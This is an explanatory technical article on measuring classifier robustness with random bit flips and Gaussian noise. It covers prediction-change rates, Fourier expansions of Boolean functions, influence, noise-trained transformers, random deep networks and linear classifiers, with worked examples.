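# Random bit flips and Gaussian noise as ways of measuring how robust a classifier is

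## The two noise models and the number they produce

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam". The input is a row of features. Some features are binary, with only two possible values, such as whether a word appears in a document. Others are continuous, such as the brightness of a pixel. Real inputs contain errors, such as a wrongly ticked box or a grainy picture, and a classifier is robust to noise if small random errors like these seldom change the label it returns.

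There is a direct way to put a number on this. Take an input x, disturb it at random to get a second input y, and check whether the classifier h gives both the same label. The probability that it does not,

P[h(x) ≠ h(y)],

is the prediction-change rate. A rate of 0.04 means that the noise changes 4% of predictions, so a lower rate means a more robust classifier. Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu (2024), in *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models*, use exactly this probability as their definition of robustness, which has the odd result that a model with more "robustness" is less robust.

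Computing the rate requires choosing a noise model, the rule that turns x into y. Two examples from Ajarra and colleagues are flipping binary features and adding Gaussian noise to continuous ones.

### Flipping bits and adding Gaussian noise

Bit-flip noise has one parameter, p, the probability that each binary feature flips, independently of the others. O'Donnell (2021), a textbook on Boolean functions, introduces the idea with an election in which the machinery sometimes garbles a vote. Each vote survives with probability ρ, and otherwise a fair coin toss replaces it. The coin toss matches the original vote half the time, so a vote flips with probability p = (1 − ρ)/2, or equivalently ρ = 1 − 2p.

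With features coded as −1 and +1, ρ is also the correlation between a uniformly random feature and its noisy copy, which is why it is called the bit correlation. At ρ = 1 there is no noise, and at ρ = 0, where p = 0.5, the noisy input carries no information about the original. Both parameters are in common use and are easy to confuse. For example, a 10% chance of garbling a bit is only a 5% chance of flipping it.

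The Hamming distance, the number of features in which x and y differ, is the natural measure of how far y has moved. Under bit-flip noise on n features, the distance equals k with probability C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of n. This is the binomial distribution, which also describes the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin.

Gaussian noise adds a separate random number to every continuous feature:

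yᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ, with each εᵢ drawn from a normal distribution of mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

The noise scale σ is in the same units as the features. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25 is heavy noise, but for blood pressure in millimetres of mercury it is negligible. Alfadly, Bibi and Ghanem (2019), in *Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks*, therefore allow each feature its own variance, and *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) also lets the noise in different features be correlated. The plain version uses the same σ for every feature. Distance here is Euclidean, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each feature.

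When p is small, bit flips leave most features unchanged and reverse a few, while Gaussian noise changes every feature, usually by a modest amount. Bit flips work poorly on continuous features such as blood pressure, which have no opposite value, and Gaussian noise works poorly on yes/no features because it turns a 1 into something like 1.13, which isn't a valid answer.

### Local and average rates

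The prediction-change rate can be local or average. The local rate describes one input, so x stays fixed and only the noise is random. For the average rate, x is random too. Ajarra and colleagues draw x from the data distribution, which real inputs come from. O'Donnell draws x uniformly from all 2ⁿ binary inputs and calls the resulting rate noise sensitivity. Boolean Zoo, a wiki on Boolean functions, uses the same name in its entry *Noise sensitivity*.

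The local and average rates can be far apart. For example, let h take three binary features and return 1 only if all three are 1, and let p = 0.05. If x is 111, the prediction changes unless all three bits stay the same, so the local rate is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. If x is 110, the prediction changes only if the last bit flips and the other two stay the same, so the local rate is 0.05 × 0.95², or 4.5%.

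| Features equal to 1 in x | Number of such inputs | Prediction h(x) | Local rate at p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 14.3% |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 4.5% |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.24% |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.01% |

The average rate over the eight inputs is 3.6%, but the local rate is four times as high at 111, the only input that gets a positive prediction. If positive predictions are the ones that matter (a loan approved, a tumour found), the average understates the relevant rate.

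*Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) defines "average-case robustness" at a single point x as the probability that the classifier returns a given class t when noise disturbs x. The average is over the noise, not over the inputs. If t is the original prediction, this probability is 1 minus the local rate.

Larger classifiers have too many cases to list, so the simplest way to estimate a local rate is Monte Carlo sampling, which runs the classifier on N randomly drawn noisy copies of x and takes the fraction whose output changes. The typical error of the estimate is √(r(1 − r)/N) for a true rate r, or about 0.6 percentage points for a rate of 3.6% and 1,000 draws. The average rate can be estimated the same way, with a new x for each draw.

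### Where the noise lands

Each noise model defines a probability distribution over the whole input space, and most of the probability mass lies some distance from x. The noisy copies therefore don't fill a small ball around x with radius p or σ.

For 100 binary features and p = 0.05, the number of flipped bits averages 5, with a standard deviation of 2.2. Only 0.6% of draws leave the input unchanged, and about 3% flip ten bits or more. All 100 bits could flip at once, but the probability, 0.05¹⁰⁰, is too small to matter. The original input x is still the most likely single outcome, which is slightly counterintuitive. Any particular input five flips away has a probability of about 2 in a billion, but there are about 75 million such inputs, and together they account for 18% of draws.

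Like random bit flips, Gaussian noise usually moves the input by nearly the same distance, and the effect is stronger. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 continuous features. At σ = 0.25, the length of the noise, meaning the Euclidean distance from x to y, is close to σ√3,072, or 13.9. Its standard deviation is only about 0.18, and fewer than one draw in a million is shorter than 13. The density of the noise is highest at x, but there is so little volume near x that almost no draws land there. In effect, the noise tests the classifier on a thin shell of radius 13.9 around x and not inside it.

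A test at σ = 0.25 in 3,072 dimensions moves the input a distance of about fifty-five times σ, and this distance grows with the square root of the number of features. When comparing results across image sizes, this matters because the same σ moves a larger image further, even though the change to each pixel is no larger.

### A changed prediction and a wrong one

The prediction-change rate compares a classifier's predictions on the same inputs with and without noise. It does not use the true labels, so a changed prediction can be an error, a correction, or a correct response to noise that changed the input's true class.

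In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) distinguish three definitions that researchers use for a failure on a disturbed input x′. Write c for the function that gives the true label. The definitions compare h(x′) with the old prediction h(x), the old true label c(x), or the new true label c(x′). Only a mismatch with c(x′) guarantees that the classifier is wrong about x′. The three definitions agree if the classifier was right about x and the disturbance is too small to change the true label. Both conditions are usually reasonable for a faintly grainy photograph of a cat, since the picture still shows a cat.

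For binary data the second condition can fail badly. Suppose the true label in the three-feature example is 1 only when all three features are 1, which is also the classifier's rule. The classifier then makes no mistakes on any input, but its prediction-change rate is still 3.6%, and every change is correct.

The prediction-change rate depends only on the classifier and the data distribution, so an auditor can estimate it on unlabelled inputs. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) point out in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* that their measures of robustness also depend only on these two things, while the error rate depends on the true labels as well.

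### Random noise and a worst-case search

Other robustness research looks for the smallest change, in any direction, that switches the prediction. For continuous features, Fawzi and colleagues define it as the minimum Euclidean length of r such that x and x + r get different labels. For binary features, the equivalent is the smallest number of flips. This worst-case distance matters to attackers and for certificates, which are proofs that no change below a stated size alters the prediction.

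The three-feature example shows what each measure leaves out. The inputs 111 and 110 are both one flip away from a changed prediction, so their worst-case distances are equal. But the local rate is three times as high at 111, because any of three flips changes the prediction there, while only one does at 110. Worst-case distance measures how far away the nearest input with a different label is, but not how many such inputs there are. The local rate weights all of them by probability, so it can be tiny even when one is very close.

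The gap between robustness to random noise and worst-case robustness is large in high dimensions. Suppose a flat boundary between two classes lies at distance 1 from an image with 3,072 features. A push of length 1 straight at the boundary reaches it. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 has a length of about 13.9, but that length is spread over 3,072 directions, and the component toward the boundary has a standard deviation of only 0.25. The noise crosses the boundary only when that component is more than four standard deviations above its mean, which happens about three times in 100,000. Fawzi and colleagues prove more generally that, for linear classifiers and noise drawn uniformly from a sphere, robustness to random noise exceeds worst-case robustness by a factor proportional to √d, where d is the number of features. Gaussian noise behaves similarly because in high dimensions it is nearly uniform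 on a sphere.

The contrast is even starker for binary inputs. A result by Diochnos and colleagues implies that if a classifier is wrong on 1% of uniformly random 10,000-bit inputs, then for at least half of all inputs, flipping some set of roughly 117 bits produces an input that the classifier gets wrong. Random noise that flips each bit with probability 0.05 changes about 500 bits, more than four times as many, but the noisy input is still uniformly random, so the classifier is still wrong on exactly 1% of noisy inputs.

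A low prediction-change rate is therefore no evidence that a classifier is safe from an attacker. A high rate is good, though not quite conclusive, evidence that it is vulnerable, because if most noisy copies of x change the prediction, a perturbation of roughly the typical noise length, or less, is enough to change it.

*Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* connects the local rate to worst-case robustness for noise confined to a ball. Worst-case robustness depends on whether any noisy copy in the ball changes class, and the local rate measures how many do, so a rate of zero can indicate worst-case robustness. This check doesn't work for bit flips or Gaussian noise, because neither is confined to a region around the input. Every binary input has some chance of turning into every other, so the local rate is above zero for any classifier that ever returns a second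 label.

### The constant classifier

Under bit-flip noise with p strictly between 0 and 1, only a classifier that gives every input the same label has a rate of exactly zero, so a perfectly robust classifier is useless. Fawzi and colleagues mention this case in a footnote, and Bun's lecture notes *Influence and Stability* (2022) list constant functions as "very stable" at every noise level.

Nearly constant classifiers get much of the same benefit. If h gives its rarer label to a fraction α of uniformly random inputs, its average rate is at most 2α at any flip probability, because the prediction changes only if x or y has the rarer label, and each has it with probability α. O'Donnell sets this bound as an exercise. A classifier that returns a positive result for 1% of inputs therefore cannot have an average rate above 2%, even if those inputs are chosen at random.

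A classifier can also be accurate without being robust. Fawzi and colleagues construct small images that contain either a vertical or a horizontal line, then slightly brighten every pixel in one class and slightly darken every pixel in the other. A linear classifier can label every image correctly using only total brightness, but an almost invisible shift in brightness can change its answer. Because accuracy and robustness are separate properties, a prediction-change rate means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

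*ACTS A multi-tier benchmark evaluating LLM cipher identification under controlled blind conditions* (Ibrahim and Salama, 2026) includes a score that looks better than it is. The benchmark tested methods for identifying which of seven encryption algorithms produced a file. One method was a fixed rule that used only file size. A size that is a multiple of 8 but not of 16 points to one family of algorithms, a multiple of 16 to another, and so on. Another method was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, trained on byte statistics and file size. Ibrahim and Salama added noise by flipping one or ten randomly chosen bytes in each of 700 files, so the number of changes was fixed, unlike in the bit-flip model.

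| Method | Predictions changed, 1 byte | Predictions changed, 10 bytes | Accuracy on 700 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size rule | 0.0% | 0.0% | 44.4–51.4%, depending on how it breaks ties |
| Random forest | 4.3% | 8.6% | 61.6% |

The size rule clearly has the best prediction-change rate. Ibrahim and Salama call its robustness "vacuous", which seems right, since the rule uses only file size and flipping bytes does not change that. On this test the rule is equivalent to a constant classifier, although it is not strictly one, because all of its predictions changed when they changed the file sizes.

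A zero does not always have this explanation. Two linear classifiers in the same benchmark also scored 0.0% under byte flips, but they do depend on the contents of the file, because masking the last 16 bytes without changing the size altered about 1% of their predictions. Their accuracy, around 43%, was no better than the size rule's. An auditor could not have learned from the byte-flip rate and accuracy alone that these methods work differently, and needed a second kind of disturbance to find out.

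## Boolean functions, and networks that compute them, under bit flips

When every feature is binary and every input is equally likely, the average prediction-change rate has an exact formula from the study of Boolean functions, which take n bits and return one bit. A classifier with two labels and n binary features is a Boolean function, whether it is a voting rule or a neural network.

### Writing a classifier as a polynomial

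Code the features and the labels as −1 and +1. Every Boolean function then equals exactly one polynomial in which no variable appears squared. For example, the majority of three bits, which returns whichever value occurs at least twice, is

Maj₃(x) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

At x = (1, 1, −1), the four terms sum to ½ + ½ − ½ + ½ = 1, which is the correct majority.

This polynomial is the function's Fourier expansion. In his lecture notes *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, O'Donnell (2012) shows how to build it for any classifier h. For each possible input a, the product of the factors (1 + aᵢxᵢ)/2 equals 1 at x = a and 0 at every other input. Multiplying each product by h(a) and adding the results for all 2ⁿ inputs gives a polynomial that agrees with h at every input.

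The general form is

h(x) = Σ ĥ(S) x^S,

where the sum runs over all subsets S of the features and x^S is the product of the bits in S. This product is the parity of S. It is −1 if an odd number of the bits in S are −1, and +1 otherwise. The Fourier coefficient ĥ(S) is the mean of h(x)x^S over all inputs, so it measures how closely the classifier's output follows that parity. For the empty set, the coefficient is simply the mean output, which is zero if the classifier is balanced, meaning that it returns both labels equally often.

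Over uniformly random inputs, the product of two different parities averages to zero. Since h(x)² is always 1, it follows that the squared coefficients add up to 1. They therefore behave like probabilities spread over the subsets. O'Donnell calls the total for all subsets of size k the weight at level k. The majority of three bits has weight ¾ at level 1 and ¼ at level 3. (The lecture notes give ½ for both, which is a slip, because level 1 has three coefficients of ½ and each contributes ¼.)

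### The formula for the rate

Noise stability is the mean of h(x)h(y), where y is the noisy copy of x. Replacing both factors by their expansions gives a sum over pairs of subsets S and T, in which each term is ĥ(S)ĥ(T) times the mean of x^S y^T. If S and T differ, some feature belongs to only one of them. Its bit then appears in the product without a partner, and since it is equally likely to be −1 or +1, the mean is zero. If S and T are the same, the product consists of |S| independent factors xᵢyᵢ, each with mean ρ. Only these terms survive, which gives

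noise stability = Σ ρ^|S| ĥ(S)².

The product h(x)h(y) is 1 when the two predictions agree and −1 when they differ, so the stability is 1 minus twice the prediction-change rate. Rearranging gives

rate = (1 − stability)/2 = Σ ĥ(S)² (1 − ρ^|S|)/2.

A parity of k bits has rate (1 − ρᵏ)/2, so every classifier's average rate is a weighted average of parity rates. A classifier with most of its weight at high levels is fragile under bit flips.

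We can check this with the classifier from the previous section that returns a positive label only when all three features are positive. Its coefficient for the empty set is −¾, and its other seven coefficients are all ¼. At ρ = 0.9 the stability is (9 + 3 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.81 + 0.729)/16, or 0.929, so the label changes 3.6% of the time. Listing all eight inputs gave the same answer.

The expansion also gives local rates. For a fixed x, averaging over the noise multiplies each coefficient by ρ^|S|, so the mean prediction on noisy copies of x is m(x) = Σ ρ^|S| ĥ(S) x^S. The operation that turns h into m is called the noise operator. The local rate at x is (1 − h(x)m(x))/2. For the majority of three bits at p = 0.05, this rate is 0.7% when all three bits agree and 9.3% when they split two to one.

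The average error rate depends strongly on the assumption that inputs are uniform. Under that assumption, a quarter of inputs are unanimous, and the weighted average of those two rates is 7.1%. But if the three features are near-duplicates that always agree in the real data, every real input is unanimous and the average rate is 0.7%, one tenth as high, for the same classifier and noise.

A function of 20 bits already has about a million coefficients, so for larger classifiers an auditor has to estimate the important ones from queries.

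### One bit, a parity and a majority

The simplest balanced classifier copies one bit and ignores the rest. It is called a dictator function because, if the bits are votes, one voter decides the outcome. All its weight is at level 1, so its rate is exactly p, or 5% at p = 0.05. No balanced classifier has a lower rate when p is below 0.5, because a balanced classifier has no weight on the empty set and the parity rate at the remaining levels is smallest at level 1.

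The parity of 20 bits has all its weight at level 20, so its stability is 0.9²⁰, or 0.12, and its rate is 43.9%. The rate is close to 50% because the prediction changes whenever an odd number of bits flip, and one bit flips on average. The local rate is the same at every input.

Majority lies between the two. For three bits the rate is 7.1%, for five it is 8.5%, and as the number of bits grows it approaches

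arccos(ρ)/π,

which is 14.4% at ρ = 0.9. The reason is that the sum of many random bits is approximately Gaussian. The sums for x and y become a pair of Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, and arccos(ρ)/π is the probability that such a pair has opposite signs, a result known as Sheppard's formula. The corresponding calculation for Gaussian noise belongs with linear classifiers.

For small p this limit is about 0.64√p, so at p = 0.01 noise changes the majority vote of a very large number of bits 6.4% of the time. Cutting p to a quarter only halves this rate, whereas it cuts the rate for a dictator to a quarter.

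Square-root growth is also the worst case for a weighted majority, which gives each bit its own weight and returns the sign of the total. Peres (2004), in *Noise Stability of Weighted Majority*, proves that the rate at which the output changes is at most a constant times √p, whatever the weights and the number of bits. An earlier bound was a constant times p^¼. At p = 0.0001, the earlier bound is a constant times 0.1, and Peres's is a constant times 0.01.

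### Influence, and the slope at zero noise

The influence of a feature is the probability that flipping it alone changes the prediction on a random input. Flipping bit i reverses the sign of every Fourier term that contains xᵢ and leaves the others unchanged, so the influence of i is the sum of the squared Fourier coefficients ĥ(S)² over all subsets S that contain i.

Adding up the influences of all the features gives the total influence, I. A subset of size k is counted k times in this sum, once for each of its members, so

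I = Σ |S| ĥ(S)².

Total influence is also the average sensitivity, where the sensitivity of an input is the number of single flips that change its prediction.

Differentiating the rate formula with respect to p, with ρ = 1 − 2p, shows that I is the slope of the rate at p = 0. When p is tiny, there is almost never more than one flip. Each bit flips with probability p, and the flip changes the prediction with probability equal to that bit's influence, so the rate is close to pI. As p grows towards 0.5, the curve bends downwards because two flips can cancel each other out, so the rate is never more than pI.

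| Classifier | Total influence | Bound pI at p = 0.05 | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive only if all three bits are | 0.75 | 3.8% | 3.6% |
| One bit copied | 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Majority of 3 bits | 1.5 | 7.5% | 7.1% |
| Majority of 101 bits | 8.0 | 40% | 14.0% |
| Parity of 20 bits | 20 | 100% | 43.9% |

The bound is tight when few flips matter and loose otherwise. In a majority of n bits, a single bit decides the outcome only when the others are tied, which happens with probability about √(2/(πn)). The total influence therefore grows like √n, while the rate at any fixed p levels off. Extrapolating from single-bit flips to p = 0.05 overestimates the rate for the 101-bit majority almost threefold.

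Limiting each feature's influence also limits how robust a balanced classifier can be. When each bit flips with probability p = 0.05, a dictator's output changes 5% of the time, the minimum for a balanced classifier, but all its influence is on one bit. *Majority is Stablest* (2016) presents the theorem of the same name, which shows that if every feature has a small enough influence, the classifier's noise stability cannot be much higher than that of majority. At p = 0.05, the output of such a balanced classifier must change at least about 14.4% of the time.

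A rate well below that figure is therefore evidence that a balanced classifier relies heavily on at least one feature. Such reliance is best if all features are equally noisy and independent, but bad if the feature it relies on can fail completely.

### Transformers trained on flipped bits

Bit strings are also convenient for testing neural networks, because the experimenter knows the true rule and can often calculate the best possible score. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by Simplicity*, used them to study transformers, the type of network behind large language models, and LSTMs, an older type that reads a sequence one item at a time. They drew random bit strings, computed each label from the clean string, and then flipped each input bit with probability p. They trained the networks on the flipped strings with the original labels to test whether the networks would learn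 the true rule well enough to apply it to clean strings.

Peters and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs to find the majority of a few relevant bits hidden among irrelevant ones (5 out of 20, 5 out of 40, and 3 out of 50). Each network had 2,000 training examples, and they ran 300 trials of each type of network at each noise level, with different starting weights and settings. At modest noise, the median transformer was more accurate than the best LSTM, and close to the best accuracy possible. On the parity of 4 bits out of 20, with 5,000 examples, runs of either network tended to succeed or fail completely. Some transformers learned the rule from noisy inputs, while the LSTMs practically never did.

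Majorities of an odd number of bits and parities are unusual, though, because smoothing doesn't change them. Bit flips are symmetric, so when inputs are uniform, the clean string given a noisy string z is distributed like a noisy copy of z. The best guess at the clean label is therefore the label that the true rule gives most often to noisy copies of z, which makes the best predictor the smoothed classifier of the true rule. For an odd majority or a parity, this is the true rule itself, so it is the right target for a network that minimises its error on noisy data.

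For other rules, training on noisy data may push a network toward the wrong function. One example is the three-bit rule that is positive only when all bits are positive. With p = 0.25, noise leaves the all-positive input intact with probability 0.75³, or 42%, so the rule labels most of its noisy copies negative. The smoothed classifier is therefore negative everywhere, and a network that always outputs negative would have the lowest possible error on the noisy data.

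Peters and colleagues tested this on 3,200 random rules, each depending on only a few of 10 bits, with flip probabilities from 0 to 0.3. The transformers usually came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy strings. But they learned the true rule only when its total influence and its accuracy on noisy data were both nearly the same as its smoothed version's. The smoothed version's total influence was never higher than the true rule's.

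For a completely random rule on a large number n of bits, the average total influence is n/2 before smoothing and about 0.34n after smoothing at p = 0.2. Smoothing can also raise a particular rule's total influence, as it does for one weighted majority of six bits at ρ = 0.2.

The results on random rules don't show whether the transformers failed because they prefer simple functions or just because the wrong rule scored better on the training data. To find out, Peters and colleagues looked for a rule that is almost as accurate on noisy data as its smoothed version but has higher total influence. They set p = 0.2 and chose a rule that depends on 8 of 14 bits and returns 1 when exactly three or four of those 8 are ones.

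The formulas above show what this trap looks like. The smoothed version also returns 1 when there are exactly two ones.

| | True rule | Smoothed version |
|---|---|---|
| Number of ones that gives output 1 | 3 or 4 | 2, 3 or 4 |
| Accuracy on noisy strings | 62.0% | 62.4% |
| Accuracy on clean strings | 100% | 89.1% |
| Total influence | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Prediction-change rate at p = 0.2 | 38.0% | 30.6% |

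The transformers moved towards the smoothed version. The LSTMs also failed, but by memorising their training data. When Peters and colleagues changed the training objective to reward high total influence, the transformers could learn the true rule, although only for a narrow range of reward strengths. This supports the view that a preference for simple functions caused the failure in this case. With the same change, the transformers still failed to learn the majority of 4 bits out of 30 at p = 0.32, where the smoothed version is much more accurate on noisy data than the true rule.

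The smoothed version, in the last row of the table, gives the wrong answer on one clean input in nine, yet it has a lower prediction-change rate than the true rule. An auditor comparing two networks by this rate alone would prefer the one that had learned the wrong rule. Constant classifiers are an extreme case of the same problem, but the smoothed version looks like a reasonable classifier.

It is unclear how often this happens outside such experiments. Peters and colleagues found that the true rules they sampled were usually identical to their smoothed versions when the flip probability was below about 0.1. They acknowledge that natural data may not be noisy enough for the effect to appear, and that they tested only independent flips on uniformly random strings.

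### The sensitivity of individual strings

Very different classifiers can have similar total influence, because it is an average. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, look instead at the sensitivity profile, which is the number of input strings with each possible sensitivity. For a dictator, every string has sensitivity 1. For the majority of 101 bits, about 16% of strings have sensitivity 51, because their bits split 51 to 50, and the rest have sensitivity 0.

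A transformer with random weights provably has, almost surely, many strings of low sensitivity once the strings are long enough. The weights that compute rules with too few strings of sensitivity 0 form a set of probability zero. Parity is one of these rules, which fits its reputation for being hard to learn. Copying the first bit is another, even though its total influence is only 1 and its prediction-change rate is the lowest of any balanced classifier. A low average rate therefore does not guarantee that a transformer can represent a rule reliably at every length.

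In experiments, Kövér and colleagues found that the profiles of randomly initialised transformers were heavily skewed towards zero and stayed so after training. The transformers reliably learned majority, which has exponentially many strings of sensitivity 0.

The theorem is about a network of fixed size that must handle arbitrarily long strings with a minimum margin of confidence. It therefore does not rule out the success of the transformers that learned the parity of 4 bits out of 20, even though every string has sensitivity 4 under that rule.

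Both studies measure sensitivity to single flips, which determines the slope of the prediction-change rate at p = 0. The rest of the curve depends on how the weight is spread over the levels, so two classifiers with the same total influence can have quite different rates at p = 0.05. For example, the 101-bit majority and a parity of 8 bits have about the same total influence, but the majority's rate is 14.0% and the parity's is 28.5%.

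### Deep networks with random weights

The effect of bit flips can be followed from layer to layer in one family of deep networks. Jonasson (2026), in *Annealed correlation and quenched noise sensitivity in biased deep neural networks*, studies networks in which every layer has n neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant called a bias, and returns the sign of the result. The weights are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1, and the biases are Gaussian with variance cn, so at c = 1 the bias varies as much as the weighted sum.

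Suppose two inputs differ in a fraction x of their bits. Each neuron in the next layer then gives different outputs for them with probability

(2/π) arcsin √(x/(1 + c)).

With no biases, this equals arccos(1 − 2x)/π, the limiting rate for majority. The same formula applies to the next layer, with the new fraction in place of x. The following results are for very wide networks given pairs of inputs that differ in 5% of their bits.

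| Layers | Neurons that differ, no biases | Neurons that differ, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.4% | 10.1% |
| 2 | 24.7% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 33.1% | 17.3% |
| 5 | 43.0% | 20.0% |
| Limit | 50% | 21.0% |

The difference caused by even a single flip grows quickly, because each layer roughly takes the square root of a small difference. Without biases, one flipped bit in 10,000 becomes a difference of 0.6% after one layer, 5% after two and 14% after three. The number of layers needed to reach a sizeable difference grows only like log log n.

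Jonasson proves that for almost every individual network with biases, the correlation between the original output and the noisy one still vanishes as n grows. The limit of 21% therefore doesn't mean that these networks are much more robust than those without biases. Their outputs agree more often because the biases make each network favour one label. If a network gives one label to 80% of inputs, two unrelated inputs get different labels only 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%, of the time. The network's prediction-change rate also approaches 32%, so flipping a few bits changes the output as often as replacing the whole input would.

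For any classifier on uniform bits, it is useful to compare the rate at which its label changes at small p with the rate at p = 0.5, where the noisy copy is a fresh random input. If the classifier gives one label to a fraction α of inputs, the rate at p = 0.5 is 2α(1 − α). A classifier whose rate at small p is already close to this is extremely sensitive, even if the rate is low. The three-bit rule that needs every bit to be positive has a rate of 3.6% at p = 0.05 and 21.9% at p = 0.5.

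The theorem has several conditions:

- The depth must grow faster than log log n, but no faster than an exponential in √n.
- The probability that noise leaves the input completely unchanged must tend to zero. For independent flips this means that the expected number of flips, pn, has to grow without limit, although p itself can shrink to zero.
- The noise must not make any Boolean function's outputs on x and y negatively correlated. Bit flips with p up to 0.5 satisfy this, because every term in the noise-stability formula is then non-negative.

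The inputs do not have to be uniform. The more serious limitation is that the result assumes random weights, as in a network before training, and a trained classifier may behave quite differently. Jonasson notes that practitioners seldom use the sign function inside a network, because it makes training hard.

Depth causes the loss of correlation, and networks of fixed depth can behave differently. *Random Spiking Neural Networks are Stable and Spectrally Simple* (Araya, Datres and Kutyniok, 2025) studies spiking networks, whose neurons accumulate input over time and fire when the total passes a threshold. It proves that a wide network with random weights usually keeps its prediction when the number of flipped bits is of order √n. For a single neuron and a fixed number of time steps, the paper's bound on the probability of a change grows like the square root of the fraction of flipped bits,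 apart from a logarithmic factor, which is the same growth as for a weighted majority. The bound gets worse with more time steps.

Araya and colleagues also use a result from O'Donnell's textbook that relates a measured rate to the Fourier expansion. If a classifier has rate r at flip probability p, at most 3r of its Fourier weight lies above level 1/p. This is because a parity of more than 1/p bits has a rate of at least 43%, so a classifier with much weight above that level could not have a low rate. For example, a measured rate of 2% at p = 0.05 means that at least 94% of the weight is on subsets of 20 features or fewer. In their experiments, both shallow and deep trained spiking networks were stable under noise, and training tended to make them more stable.

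## One linear classifier under both kinds of noise

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant b, and returns the sign of the total. This total is the score,

s(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b.

Linear classifiers, such as logistic regression and the weighted majority, accept both binary and continuous features. Their prediction-change rate has a simple formula under either noise model, so they are well suited to comparing the two models.

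### Gaussian noise and distance

The inputs with score zero form a flat boundary between the two labels. The distance from x to this boundary is D = |s(x)|/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

Gaussian noise adds Σ wᵢεᵢ to the score. A sum of independent normal variables is normal and their variances add, so this term has mean 0 and standard deviation σ‖w‖. The prediction changes when the term has the opposite sign to the score and is larger in size. Write Φ(t) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Then

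local rate = Φ(−|s(x)|/(σ‖w‖)) = Φ(−D/σ).

Gaussian noise changes the predicted class 15.9% of the time if the boundary is one σ away, 2.3% at two σ and 0.13% at three. The rate stays below 50% for any input off the boundary, because the noise is as likely to push the score away from zero as towards it.

The number of features does not appear in the formula. For the 3,072-feature image from the first section, at distance 1 from the boundary, noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 28 but changes the prediction only 2.3% of the time. A step slightly longer than 1, taken straight toward the boundary, always changes it.

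If the noise scale differs between features, √(Σ wᵢ²σᵢ²) replaces σ‖w‖. Each feature's contribution therefore depends on the product of its weight and its noise scale. Changing a feature's units from metres to centimetres doesn't affect this product, as long as the noise scale is multiplied by 100 and the weight is divided by 100.

An auditor who knows that a classifier is linear can also use the formula to calculate the distance to the decision boundary from a measured local rate. A local rate of 2.3% at σ = 0.5 implies a distance of 1, and therefore rates of 0.003% at σ = 0.25 and 15.9% at σ = 1. For other classifiers, the rate at one noise scale is much less useful for predicting the rate at another.

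### The √d gap and its conditions

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, ask how large random noise must be before it changes the prediction with some chosen probability r, and compare that size with the worst-case distance D. For a linear classifier and equal, independent Gaussian noise on d features, the formula above gives the answer directly. The noise scale must be D/z, where z is the number for which Φ(−z) = r, and noise of that scale has a typical length of

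√d · D/z.

When r = 2.3%, z is 2, so random noise has to be about ½√d times as long as the worst-case step. For d = 3,072, this factor is about 28, as in the example.

Franceschi and colleagues prove a less precise but more general theorem. For r below 1/3, the ratio lies between √d/√(2 ln(1/r)) and √d/√(1 − √(3r)), or between 20 and 64 in this example. The theorem also covers correlated noise, for which the factor of √d can disappear.

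Suppose the noise is one random brightness shift, with standard deviation 0.5, applied equally to every pixel. Each pixel is as noisy as before, but if the classifier gives every pixel the same weight, the noise no longer cancels out in the score. The score's standard deviation grows by a factor of √3,072, and the local rate at distance 1 rises from 2.3% to 48.6%. If the weights sum to zero, the shift has no effect. In general, √d is the right factor when the weights are unrelated to the directions in which the noise is strongest.

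The result extends to nonlinear classifiers if the boundary near x is almost flat, meaning that it lies between two parallel planes at distances (1 − γ)D and (1 + γ)D from x, for some small γ. The two bounds then change by factors of about 1 − γ and 1 + γ. This condition is demanding because the boundary has to stay between the planes throughout the region that the noise reaches, and for independent noise that region has a radius of order √d times D. Franceschi and colleagues note that the condition only needs to hold with high probability.

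They also prove a version for noise drawn uniformly from balls of different shapes. If each pixel gets an independent uniform error between −a and a, and the size of an attack is its largest change to any pixel, then the ratio is again of order √d for a typical set of weights. But the ratio is about 1 for a classifier that uses only one pixel, because changes to the other pixels, whether from an attack or from noise, don't affect its output.

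To test these results, they trained a linear classifier to separate the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, with 84% accuracy. For 1,000 test images, they searched for the noise size at which the classifier mislabelled 1.5% of noisy copies. A formula that assumes randomly oriented weights predicted this size well for every noise shape they tried. They set one constant in the formula using the same experiment, so the test is stronger evidence for how the noise size depends on the noise shape than for its absolute values.

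### Flipping the bits

Now let every feature be −1 or +1, and flip each one with probability p. The noisy feature yᵢ equals xᵢ with probability 1 − p and −xᵢ with probability p, so its mean is (1 − 2p)xᵢ. Its square is always 1, so its variance is 1 − (1 − 2p)², or 4p(1 − p). Adding up the features gives a noisy score with

mean (1 − 2p) Σ wᵢxᵢ + b and variance 4p(1 − p)‖w‖².

Gaussian noise adds variance but leaves the mean score where it was. Bit flips do both, because a feature that is already at +1 can only move down and a feature at −1 can only move up. If many features contribute to the score and none of them dominates, the noisy score is approximately normal. For b = 0, the local rate is then about

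Φ(−(1 − 2p)D / (2√(p(1 − p)))).

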